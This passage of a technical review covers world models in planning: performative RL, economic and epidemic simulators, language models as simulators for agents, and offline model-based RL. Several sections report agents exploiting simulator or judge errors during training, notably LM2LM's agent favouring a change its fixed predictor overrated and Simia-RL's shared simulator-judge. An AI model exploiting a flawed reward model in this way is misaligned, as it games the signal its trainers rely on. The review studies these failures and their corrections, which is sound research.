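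Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to problems too large for a table of states, and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment adjust gradually to a new policy, as customers and competitors usually would. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for this problem all aim for stable policies, and looks for an algorithm that reaches an optimal one.

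The basic theory assumes that the same policy always gets the same response. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. This excludes a rival who learns from one price war and behaves differently in the next.

There is much less evidence on how people respond to real planners. Mandal and colleagues cite recommender systems that change how users behave, and suggest that self-driving cars might do the same to pedestrians and other drivers. Their own experiments use a grid world in which a second simulated agent follows a response rule they chose. Perdomo and colleagues start with a real dataset but also model the response themselves. These experiments test what happens if others respond in a given way, but they don't measure how strongly or quickly people would respond to a real planner. Researchers could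 measure that by deploying a planner in some places and not others, for long enough that people come to expect its behaviour, and then comparing how people act in similar situations.

### World models of economies and epidemics

*Economic World Model* proposes modeling both factors of the transition explicitly. It defines an economic world model as an agent's internal representation of how an economy works, which the agent can use to simulate the consequences of its decisions. One component predicts what households, firms, banks and governments will do, and another computes the economic consequences of their combined actions.

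In the first version, neural networks imitate household decisions recorded in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey from 2014 to 2018. Equations from economic theory make up the rest of the model, with parameters chosen to match national data. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlaps with the real one by 94.9% in data from 2020 to 2024. The model is much worse at predicting how individual households change their behaviour, accounting for roughly a fifth of the variation in consumption changes and a tenth of the variation in changes in working hours. Those changes matter most for comparing policies, since the model can predict a household's level of spending fairly well from its past spending.

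The paper also tests the economic world model as a planning tool. A language model proposed tax policies, simulated them in the world model and picked one. In a scenario with an epidemic, simulated GDP by 2025 was 10.29% higher than when the language model chose policies directly. But the test used the same world model to choose the policies and to score them, so the comparison can't show whether they would work in a real economy.

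The household networks also stay fixed when the tax policy changes. Simulated households can react to lower take-home pay, but expecting a different tax system doesn't change their decision rules. Lucas objected to this assumption, although here it applies to individual households instead of the whole economy.

Comparing the economic world model with an established life-cycle model, in which people plan over their working lives and retirement, shows how much the predictions depend on such choices. When the government borrows heavily at first, both models predict higher consumption and lower total investment in the short run. The life-cycle model then predicts a 1.5% fall in productive capital, while the economic world model predicts no change. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the outcome of a policy that never happened, so the comparison can't establish which model is right.

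The paper lists changing behaviour, long delays and a shortage of data among the main obstacles to learning such models. For example, surveys record what households did but not how firms and markets responded to the same event. To address the Lucas critique, a model would also have to make household behaviour depend on expected future policy, and estimating that dependence would require evidence from several policy regimes.

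In an epidemic, a policy can also change the data on people's behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes models in which interventions work mainly through people's responses and also affect what health authorities observe. The paper cites a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they didn't wear masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% didn't. In the paper's simulation, misreporting leads the authorities to overestimate compliance and delays control of the epidemic.

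Suppose 1,000 people are infected each week and half of them take a test. The government then orders everyone who tests positive to stay at home, so some people avoid testing. If infections stay at 1,000 but only 30% now take a test, reported cases fall from 500 to 300. A world model trained to predict reported cases would learn that the order cuts the epidemic by 40%, and a planner using it would recommend the order again.

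## Language models as planners and as simulators

A language model needed thousands of training examples from Diplomacy to predict the game's board. Many agents use a general-purpose language model as their world model without this kind of training. Its training text already includes descriptions of kitchens, shops and web pages, so a designer can ask it what would happen if the agent clicked a button.

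### Propose, predict, score, act

An agent of this kind repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Add to basket" or opening a list of filters.
2. The same model, or another one, describes what the agent would see after each action.
3. A scorer, usually also a language model, rates each action using the predicted result.
4. The agent takes the highest-rated action, observes the real result and starts again.

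This is model predictive control with text in place of numbers, and it often looks only one step ahead.

WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues released in late 2024, is an early example. Chen and Chen (2026) report in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* that it raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 26% to 37% on a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The WMA web agent, by Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues, has a similar design but uses a world model trained for the purpose. A web page can contain thousands of tokens of code, and a click usually changes very little of it. WMA's world model therefore predicts a short description of the change, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text world models.

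The WebDreamer paper also compared prediction formats. Descriptions of the change to the page worked about as well as the page's full code over short horizons, but got worse fastest as the horizon grew.

Both teams also removed the world model to test what it contributed. Chen and Chen object that this removes all the text about each action along with the prediction, so either the text or the prediction could be responsible for the gain. WMA's developers had already found that an agent using a general model's predictions could do worse than one with no predictions, although the same agent chose far better when it saw the true outcomes. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but Chen and Chen's objection still matters.

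An agent that uses this loop can fail for three different reasons. Its predictions may be poor. They may be good, but the agent requests them at the wrong time, misreads them or ignores them. Or they may be reasonable on average, but the agent keeps choosing plans whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic.

Replacing the model's predictions with real outcomes helps show why an agent chooses poorly. If its choices stay poor, the problem is how it uses predictions. If they improve, inaccurate predictions were part of the problem, either in general or for the plans the agent favoured. When the agent favours plans that the model overrates, the gap between predicted and real results is larger for chosen plans than for random ones, and it grows with more search or training.

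### Whose actions does the text describe?

A general language model is trained on text about what millions of people did, rather than on data collected by a single policy. The text often omits their reasons, so the earlier argument about endogeneity should apply.

Suppose half of all server crashes come from a memory leak, which a restart fixes 90% of the time. Restarting does nothing for the other half. Administrators check the cause first and restart only when there is a leak, but their online posts mention only the restart and whether it worked. A model trained on these posts predicts that a restart will work 90% of the time. An agent that relies on this prediction and restarts every crashed server succeeds only 45% of the time, because the prediction holds only for servers that administrators chose to restart after finding a leak.

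This is an inference from the general argument, not an experimental finding. Text also has an advantage over a robot's log because people often write down why they acted, and manuals describe how a system works regardless of who is using it. A model trained on enough of both kinds of text might learn when restarting helps. The agent would still have to check for a leak and put the result in the prompt.

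World models trained for a particular environment usually rely on data collected by a narrower policy. Li and colleagues describe a project that recorded 40,000 to 70,000 runs by GPT-4o in each of five text environments. Models trained on these runs predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in the more structured environments. As with any world model, that accuracy may not hold for an agent that behaves very differently from the one that produced the training data, in this case GPT-4o.

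*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) first trained a language model to predict what happens in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent does chores, and then trained it to do the chores. The model scored 84.4% when the prediction data came from the agent's own attempts and 74.0% when they came from expert demonstrations. This gap fits the endogeneity argument, but it could also reflect a lack of coverage, because experts rarely show what happens after a mistake. Changing other settings, such as how strictly to grade the predictions, also lowered the score by 6 to 13 points, so the default settings may just have suited the agent's own data.

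### Legal moves and useful moves

Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, allows a cleaner comparison because a program can generate any kind of training data. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter language model on equal numbers of plans from three sources. These were random legal moves, with the final position as the goal; random walks that never returned to an earlier position; and near-optimal plans from a conventional planning program. All the training puzzles had three to five blocks.

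The researchers tested whether each model could reach the goal. They also stopped plans at a random point and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to every legal next move than to any illegal one. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Training data | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Legal moves all ranked above illegal ones | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
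| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The model trained on plain random walks was by far the best at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones, but it solved none of the larger puzzles. 72% of its six-block plans contained only legal moves, a higher share than for either of the other models, but the plans didn't lead to the goal. Its training walks were only a few steps long and often doubled back, so they contained little information about how to make progress over a long plan.

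The 9% score for optimal plans reflects the policy that the models learned, and doesn't prove that they lack information about the rules. These models output the probability that the planner in the training data would make a move, which isn't the same as the probability that the move is legal. A good imitation of an optimal planner should assign almost no probability to a legal but pointless move.

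Emami and colleagues found evidence that the models' internal activations encode which moves are legal. Simple linear classifiers trained on these activations separated legal from illegal moves almost perfectly for all three kinds of training data. The classifiers also continued to work well on larger puzzles, where the models' plans were failing. The experiments didn't test whether the models use this information when they plan.

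Emami and colleagues conclude that broad coverage of positions helps a model recover the rules. Their planning results give less support for using broad coverage to train a model to plan. On the larger puzzles, models trained on optimal plans did at least as well as models trained on either kind of random walk, though their lead over those trained on walks without repeats was small compared with the variation between training runs.

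### Changing only the prediction

Chen and Chen went back to the question that the WebDreamer and WMA ablations had left open. At 1,590 decision points in ALFWorld, they offered an agent four actions, one of which was impossible in the current state. They kept the scorer the same and changed only the note that accompanied each action. A conventional planning program worked out which action was best. The table shows how often the agent chose it, for three open models that each wrote and scored their own predictions:

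| Note on each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The real outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

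Notes containing real outcomes raised the scorer's accuracy by 8 to 11 points, and swapped predictions lowered it, so the notes did influence the scorer. But the models' own predictions had no measurable effect. Since the scorer could use a correct note well, the problem was in the predictions.

Much depended on whether the model correctly predicted if an action was possible. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was next to a bin containing a CD it needed, and it correctly gave its highest rating, 7.34 out of 9, to picking up the CD. It then predicted that going to the bin, where it already was, would reveal the CD, although the game would have responded "Nothing happens." This prediction raised the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, so the agent chose it.

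People seldom write about trying to pick up something that isn't there, so the optimism may come partly from the training text. That would be another effect of the policy that produced the data, though a small model may also be bad at keeping track of objects.

The two larger models predicted success for only about a quarter of the impossible actions. Their predictions still didn't help, because they mostly identified failures the scorer had already accounted for. Predictions from a better-informed model were more useful. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when it received Qwen-27B's predictions.

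The results were different over whole games, where the agent had to propose its own actions and remember what it had already seen. These are the success rates in 134 unseen games:

| Method | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the model's first choice, with no lookahead | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Score several actions without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Add what the agent last saw at each destination | 87.3% | 72.4% |
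| Add the model's own predictions | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Add real outcomes | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen-27B's own predictions were as useful as real outcomes, although most were wrong in detail. When the agent went somewhere new because the model predicted the target was there, it found the target 32% of the time, compared with the usual 16%, so the predictions contained some information about where things tend to be. A plain reminder of what the agent had seen earlier produced two-thirds of the gain, which suggests that the notes mainly saved the scorer from searching a long history.

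With Gemma-31B, the agent did worse when it scored the actions than when it took its first choice. Scoring them by their real outcomes only matched the first choice, so better predictions wouldn't have made scoring an improvement. The experiment covers one text environment, one-step lookahead and a single random seed for the full games, so the balance between memory and prediction may differ on the web.

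Training an agent to write predictions doesn't ensure that they are any good. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, fine-tuned a small model on examples that included forecasts and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned the format, but its forecasts were often wrong or misleading. Their remedy starts with much more training on agents' records, with summaries of what happened next inserted before a random selection of the actions. Reinforcement learning then rewards forecasts whose key words turn up in the later steps, and also scores the model's stated confidence q:

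reward = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. A confidence of 0.9 before a failure costs 0.81, while a confidence of 0.2 costs only 0.04. On search and mathematics tasks, this did better than the other training methods they compared.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Chen and Chen's agent received a note on every action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let agents choose when to get a prediction. They tested nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on four tasks, including a box-pushing puzzle and robot manipulation. At each step, an agent could act or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The predictions were therefore correct, and any failure had to come from how the agents used them.

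Access to the simulator made most models worse on average, except the GPT-5 family. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Llama models used it most but gained little, and the larger GPT models used it less than the smaller ones. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, where a video generator served as the simulator instead of an exact copy, agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Performance fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or required.

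Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to how agents chose what to simulate, interpreted the result and turned it into an action. The test procedure may have added to the problem, because each simulation used one of the agent's limited steps, leaving fewer for real moves. The newest models tested were from 2025, and later models may be better at using simulations.

The contrast with ALFWorld suggests that much of the difficulty lies in managing the simulator. Even an eight-billion-parameter model chose better actions when a fixed procedure simulated every action and placed the correct result beside it.

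### Training an agent inside a language model

A language model can also replace the environment during training. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Simia-RL. An agent learns office tasks by sending commands to OpenAI's o4-mini, which makes up the software's replies. At the end of each attempt, o4-mini also judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

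The simulator has no access to the real data. When an agent looks up an airline customer, for example, the simulator generates a fictional date of birth, address and payment card. A planner couldn't use this reply to decide what to do for a real customer. For training, though, it may be enough that the reply has the right form and the agent learns how to respond to it.

The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters on tasks that involve one application, then tested it on tasks that involve two or three:

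| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on simulated examples | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, the simulator did better than the real software. The percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make its lead only two or three tasks in each. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gives more helpful feedback. Where the real software returns a fixed error message, o4-mini might explain that a meeting overlaps with lunch. If they are right, the simulator helped because it was less faithful to the software. o4-mini is also a much stronger model than the agent, so the agent may have picked up some of its knowledge from the feedback.

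Using one model as both simulator and judge lets the policy exploit the model's errors. If o4-mini wrongly predicts that a command works, it will simulate a success and then reward it. Any exploitation during the 64 training steps wasn't enough to cancel the gains on the benchmark, but longer training would give the policy more opportunity to exploit the same errors. Comparing the judge's verdicts with real results at several points in training would show whether they increasingly disagree.

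### Correcting the rewards with a few real runs

The case for a simulator is strongest where real trials are expensive. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, train agents that write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. Scoring a program normally means running it, often on its own graphics processor. Their method, World Model RL (WMRL), asks a language model to predict the score and runs only about 10% of the groups of programs for real. They describe the predicted score r̂ as

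r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the real score, b is a systematic error that can differ from program to program, and ξ is random noise.

Training compares several programs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a bias shared by all of them cancels out. Suppose three programs have real scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Adding 0.1 to each doesn't change which programs are reinforced, but adding 0.5 to only the worst gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is now 0.67, so training reinforces the worst program and discourages the middle one.

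Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible one. When training uses only predicted rewards, the bound includes a term that grows with the square of the largest bias, and neither longer training nor smaller steps remove it.

They make two corrections. The real runs provide pairs of predicted and real scores, from which the software fits a curve that converts one into the other. It refits the curve as new pairs arrive. The software also gives each real result more weight than a predicted one:

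weight = 1 + (current squared error) / (squared error at the end of a warm-up period)

At the end of the warm-up the weight is 2, so real runs of 10% of the groups contribute 18% of the total. If the squared error then quadruples, the weight rises to 5 and these runs contribute 36%.

The curve can never fall as the predicted score rises, so it can't reverse the order of two programs that the predictor ranked wrongly. In the example, it could lower the 0.7 until it tied with the 0.5, but no further. Correcting the ranking requires real runs or a better predictor.

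The untrained agent, which has nine billion parameters, reached an average percentile position on competition leaderboards of 9.6 on the first benchmark and 23.9 on the second.

| Source of rewards | Computing time (GPU-hours) | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, without corrections | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
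| Both, with corrections | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone achieved 71% of the improvement from real runs on one benchmark and 56% on the other. Adding real runs without the corrections helped only a little. The predictor was the same model as the untrained agent, so these gains, unlike Simia-RL's, can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. The proof doesn't explain why the corrected method beat training on real runs alone, since it shows only that the two should approach the same optimum.

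### A predictor that became worse than chance

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of a language-model agent exploiting its simulator. The agent proposes changes to the recipe for training a small language model, such as a different optimiser. Each real test requires training the small model from scratch, and the researchers estimate that testing every proposal this way in a typical training run for the agent would cost more than $16 million.

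Their method, LM2LM, uses GPT-6 Sol to predict how much each proposal would help, with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, learns from these predictions by reinforcement learning. At three points in training, the researchers run some of the agent's current proposals that the predictor rates most highly and add the results to the prompt, bringing the total to 200 experiments.

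Lin and colleagues compared this with a predictor that kept its original 100 results. They measured accuracy as how often the predictor picked the better of two proposals for the same problem, so guessing would score 0.5. They extended training to 128 steps for this comparison, with a fourth round of real experiments for LM2LM. The fixed predictor's accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, while the updated predictor's accuracy was still 0.61 at step 128.

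An accuracy of 0.37 means that the predictor usually preferred the worse proposal, and the agent was learning from those preferences. A shift to unfamiliar proposals alone might have lowered accuracy only towards 0.5. The gap between predicted and real rewards also grew sharply after step 64, as expected when an agent selects plans that the predictor overrates.

For example, the original predictor overrated a change to the optimiser for NanoChat, a small open-source language model. It predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on the researchers' scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. By step 64, the agent trained with the fixed predictor had raised this change's share of its NanoChat proposals from 30% to 79%. In the version with an updated predictor, the first round of real experiments exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

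The agent's proposals changed along with the predictor, so the better accuracy might have come from easier proposals. Lin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same proposals with the original 100 results. Accuracy at step 96 fell from 0.61 to 0.46, so the improvement came from the new results.

The choice of experiments also mattered. The table compares the average gain on new problems from three ways of using 200 real experiments. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well the resulting model predicts text.

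| How the second 100 experiments were chosen | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's most highly rated proposals | 17.1 |
| Random proposals from the original collection | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the current agent | 10.8 |

Random proposals from the current agent did worst, so recent data alone evidently weren't enough. Lin and colleagues suggest that random selection can miss the overrated changes that training is about to reinforce, or add misleading results. Testing the top-rated proposals finds those changes directly, but it is less likely to find good proposals that the predictor underrates, because they seldom rank at the top.

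### Learning from mistakes during use

An agent sees the real result of every action it takes during a task, so it can check its world model against those results without extra experiments. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that does this without changing the language model's parameters.

WorldEvolver starts with an empty memory and records what happened after each action. To predict the result of a new action, it retrieves the five past cases whose actions share the most words with it and adds them to the prompt. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a general rule to avoid the mistake, and later results raise or lower the rule's score. The system also hides predictions from the agent if the language model assigned them a low average probability, but this filter can't catch wrong predictions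 with a high average probability.

For one version of Google's Gemma 4, the memory raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the real response from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld, a text environment for school science experiments. Some of this improvement came from learning the environment's exact wording. A measure of similarity in meaning rose much less in ALFWorld, from 68 to 80 out of 100.

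The gains in planning were far smaller. With a standard agent design, the same model's success rate rose from 23.9% to 26.1% in ALFWorld, or three more tasks out of 134. In ScienceWorld it rose from 44.4% to 52.2%, or seven more tasks out of 90. GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, improved in two of four comparisons and got worse in the other two, but all four changes were within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues think this model could already work out the effects of most actions without help.

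Clearing the memory before each recorded run cut the share of exact predictions in ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%. In the planning test, clearing it before each new task lowered success rates by only about one percentage point. The agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts, so it could relearn much of what it had lost. It could also recover from many wrong predictions, because it saw the real result after every action and could try something else.

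## Offline reinforcement learning and keeping the plan near the data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log, as Dreamer 4 does, and can't try anything out before deployment. It therefore can't discover a false prediction by trial until its policy is driving a car or choosing a patient's treatment. Until then, further training only draws the policy towards the actions it overrates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Sergey Levine and colleagues, is a standard introduction to the problem.

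### Worse than the agent that supplied the data

An early demonstration came from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Their agents had no world model. They learned a function Q(s,a), the predicted return from taking action a in state s, by repeatedly moving it towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The log contains the reward r and the next state s′, but it may contain nothing like π(s′), the action the new policy would take there, so the value of that action is a guess. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The guesses can be too high or too low, but the policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so the overestimates spread to earlier states.

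An experiment tested a standard algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted and recorded data, and another learned from the recordings without ever acting. The recordings came from a long, deliberately noisy training run, from a trained expert, or from an agent that was learning at the same time from the same data. In every case, the agent that never acted did much worse than the one that supplied the data. The third case is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and only the acting agent could test its own mistakes. The gap there was large in every trial.

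*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also found that existing algorithms did worse in Atari games than the policy that collected the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, considers only actions similar to those in the log and picks the best of them. For deterministic environments with finitely many states, they prove that a simple version does at least as well as the old policy from any state in the log. But the cautious shopkeeper's log contains only one order for each stock level, so BCQ would keep topping the shelf up to two, at a cost of 2.2 an evening instead of 1.2. A world model can predict what an untried order would do, but it is hard to decide how far to trust the prediction.

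### Charging the policy for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the policy leave the data but make it pay for doing so. They replace the reward with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

where u(s,a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the price.

The argument for this penalty uses the same step as the simulation lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u is at least the share of probability that the model misplaces. One wrong step can then inflate the predicted return by at most γHu, where H is the effective horizon. If λ = γH, the penalties along a rollout add up to at least the largest possible overestimate, so for every policy

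real return ≥ return in the model − λU

where U is the expected discounted sum of u along the policy's rollouts. The right-hand side is the penalised return, which the planner can calculate without touching the real environment. A policy with a penalised return of 50 will earn at least 50 on average.

A guarantee of at least 50 isn't much use if some other policy would earn 90. But the model can underrate that other policy by at most λU, using its own U, and the penalty takes off another λU. The policy that MOPO chooses therefore satisfies

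real return of the chosen policy ≥ real return of any other policy − 2λU

U should be small for the old policy, because the model learned from that policy's data. MOPO should therefore do about as well as the old policy or better, and it can approach the best policy if the best policy stays where the model is accurate.

To see the penalty reverse a bad choice, take the warehouse robot and its ramp. The robot can deliver a parcel along a familiar corridor or over the ramp, in ten steps either way. The model predicts a total reward of 6 for the corridor, which is correct, and 9 for the ramp, where the wheels actually slip and the reward is 5. Let u be 0.02 on familiar steps and 0.5 on the four steps spent on the ramp itself. Ignoring discounting, U is 0.2 for the corridor and 2.12 for the ramp route:

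| Price of uncertainty, λ | Corridor's score | Ramp's score | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | Ramp |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | Ramp |
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.8 | Corridor |
| 5 | 5.0 | −1.6 | Corridor |

The choice changes at a λ of about 1.6. But the log could have produced the same table if the ramp had been dry and actually worth 9, and then the penalty would have left the robot 3 worse off.

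The value of λ in the proof is too large to use. With γ = 0.99 it is 99, so the penalty for misplacing 1% of the probability would cancel almost all the reward available in a step. The true u also can't be calculated, so Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict a next state and a spread around it, and use the largest predicted spread instead. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose, so the lower bound is proved only for the idealised algorithm. *WOMBET* (2026), which applies a similar penalty during planning, also has to assume that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the true error.

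Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The logs come from a random policy, a partly trained one ("medium"), everything an agent experienced while training up to a certain level of skill ("mixed", now usually "medium-replay"), or a blend of expert and weaker policies ("medium-expert"). These are the 2020 scores, averaged over three robots. BRAC-v is a method without a world model that penalises departures from the policy that produced the logs.

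| Data | Imitation | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | BRAC-v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 13.5 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 53.0 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 15.9 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 37.6 |

The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 datasets. MOPO was strongest on the mixed data and weak on the medium data, probably because the medium data comes from a single partly trained policy, which doesn't vary its actions enough for the model to generalise.

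Yu and colleagues also changed the reward after recording the data. In one task, the data showed a robot running, and the new reward was for jumping as well. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, MOPO without its penalty scored 2,971, and BRAC-v scored 871. In the other task, an ant-like robot had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531 and BRAC-v 2,333, but MOPO without its penalty scored only 14.

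### Ending the rollout, or training the model to be pessimistic

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict cutoff instead of a graded penalty. It counts a state-action pair as known only if the model is guaranteed to misplace at most a share α of the next-state probability. Any other action sends the imagined rollout into an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where every step has a large negative reward. The warehouse robot's rollout would enter HALT as soon as the robot drove onto the ramp, whatever lay on the other side. MOPO would let the robot cross a short unfamiliar stretch if the reward were high enough.

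The guarantee depends on how long the best policy can go before doing something unknown. With plenty of data and rewards between −1 and 1, MOReL's policy falls short of the best one by at most about

2H × E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.3 if that happens at step 500 and 73 if it happens at step 100. If the best policy needs an unknown action straight away, the limit is 200, which is the entire range of possible returns.

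Nobody can check the true error here either, so the practical version described in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains several networks and treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the idea, cutting rollouts off in a way that amounts to planning with an absorbing state, though without the large negative reward.

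Uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable, so Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, do without them. They set up a game between the policy and the model:

choose π to maximise the minimum of V(π, P̂) over all P̂ in M

M contains every transition model that is close to the best-fitting one on average over the logged data. The average covers only logged states and actions, so models in M can predict anything elsewhere.

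Training alternates between improving the policy against the current model and changing the model to lower the policy's value. For each imagined step from s to s′, the software compares r + γV(s′) with Q(s,a), the average expected from that action, then makes the outcome less likely if it was better than average and more likely if it was worse. Another part of the loss keeps the model accurate on the log. For the warehouse robot, the few logged transitions on the ramp would do little to stop the model from predicting a fall, so the policy would learn to use the corridor. If M contains the true transition function, the worst-case value is again a lower bound on the real one, but alternating small updates only approximates the worst case.

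*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, in theory, a pessimistic planner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, so the data do not have to cover every policy the planner might choose.

### Short branches from recorded states

Most of these methods also keep their rollouts short, following MBPO. As *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) describes, MBPO starts each imagined rollout from a recorded state and follows the new policy for k steps. The paper's bound for rewards of at most 1 simplifies to

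real return ≥ return from the branched rollouts − 2H²γᵏε_π − 2Hkε_m

where ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. Longer branches shrink the ε_π term, because the rollout spends more time following the new policy, but they also give the model more chances to go wrong.

With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.01, the best length k is about 230 steps. Even at that length, the deductions total roughly 660, although no policy can earn more than 100. The formula also uses the error under the new policy, which training on the old data doesn't control. A version that uses the error on the old data is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model. So the bound explains why the trade-off exists, but designers have to find k by experiment, and they usually settle on a few steps.

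*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a policy trained only on the rewards within very short branches becomes short-sighted. MBPO therefore uses a learned value function to account for rewards after the branch ends, but this causes other problems.

### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and found that performance often collapsed, which suggests that model errors are not the whole problem. With a perfect model, uncertainty penalties such as MOPO's are zero, so all the methods that use them reduce to the same procedure.

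Suppose a log covers positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, a robot moves at most one position per step, and rollouts last three steps. Position 13 can only be the end of a rollout. Training uses its value to update position 12 but never updates position 13, because no rollout continues past it. If the value network overrates position 13 by 50, position 12 will be overrated by 49.5 when γ is 0.99, and the policy will start moving the robot that way. A single network supplies all the values, so raising the estimate at 12 can also raise it at 13, and both estimates can grow without limit. Collecting more three-step rollouts doesn't help, because none of them can go past position 13 either.

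Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states. Their method, RAVL, trains several value functions and takes the lowest prediction. The value functions tend to disagree about states whose values are never updated, so taking the lowest reduces the estimates where they are least reliable. MOBILE, the other method in this table, was the leading penalty method in their comparison.

| Data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
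| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Two other findings support this explanation. In the D4RL runs where values exploded, imagined rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain those values, but they stayed below 10. In a small test environment, correcting the values at edge-of-reach states fixed the problem, even though these states made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

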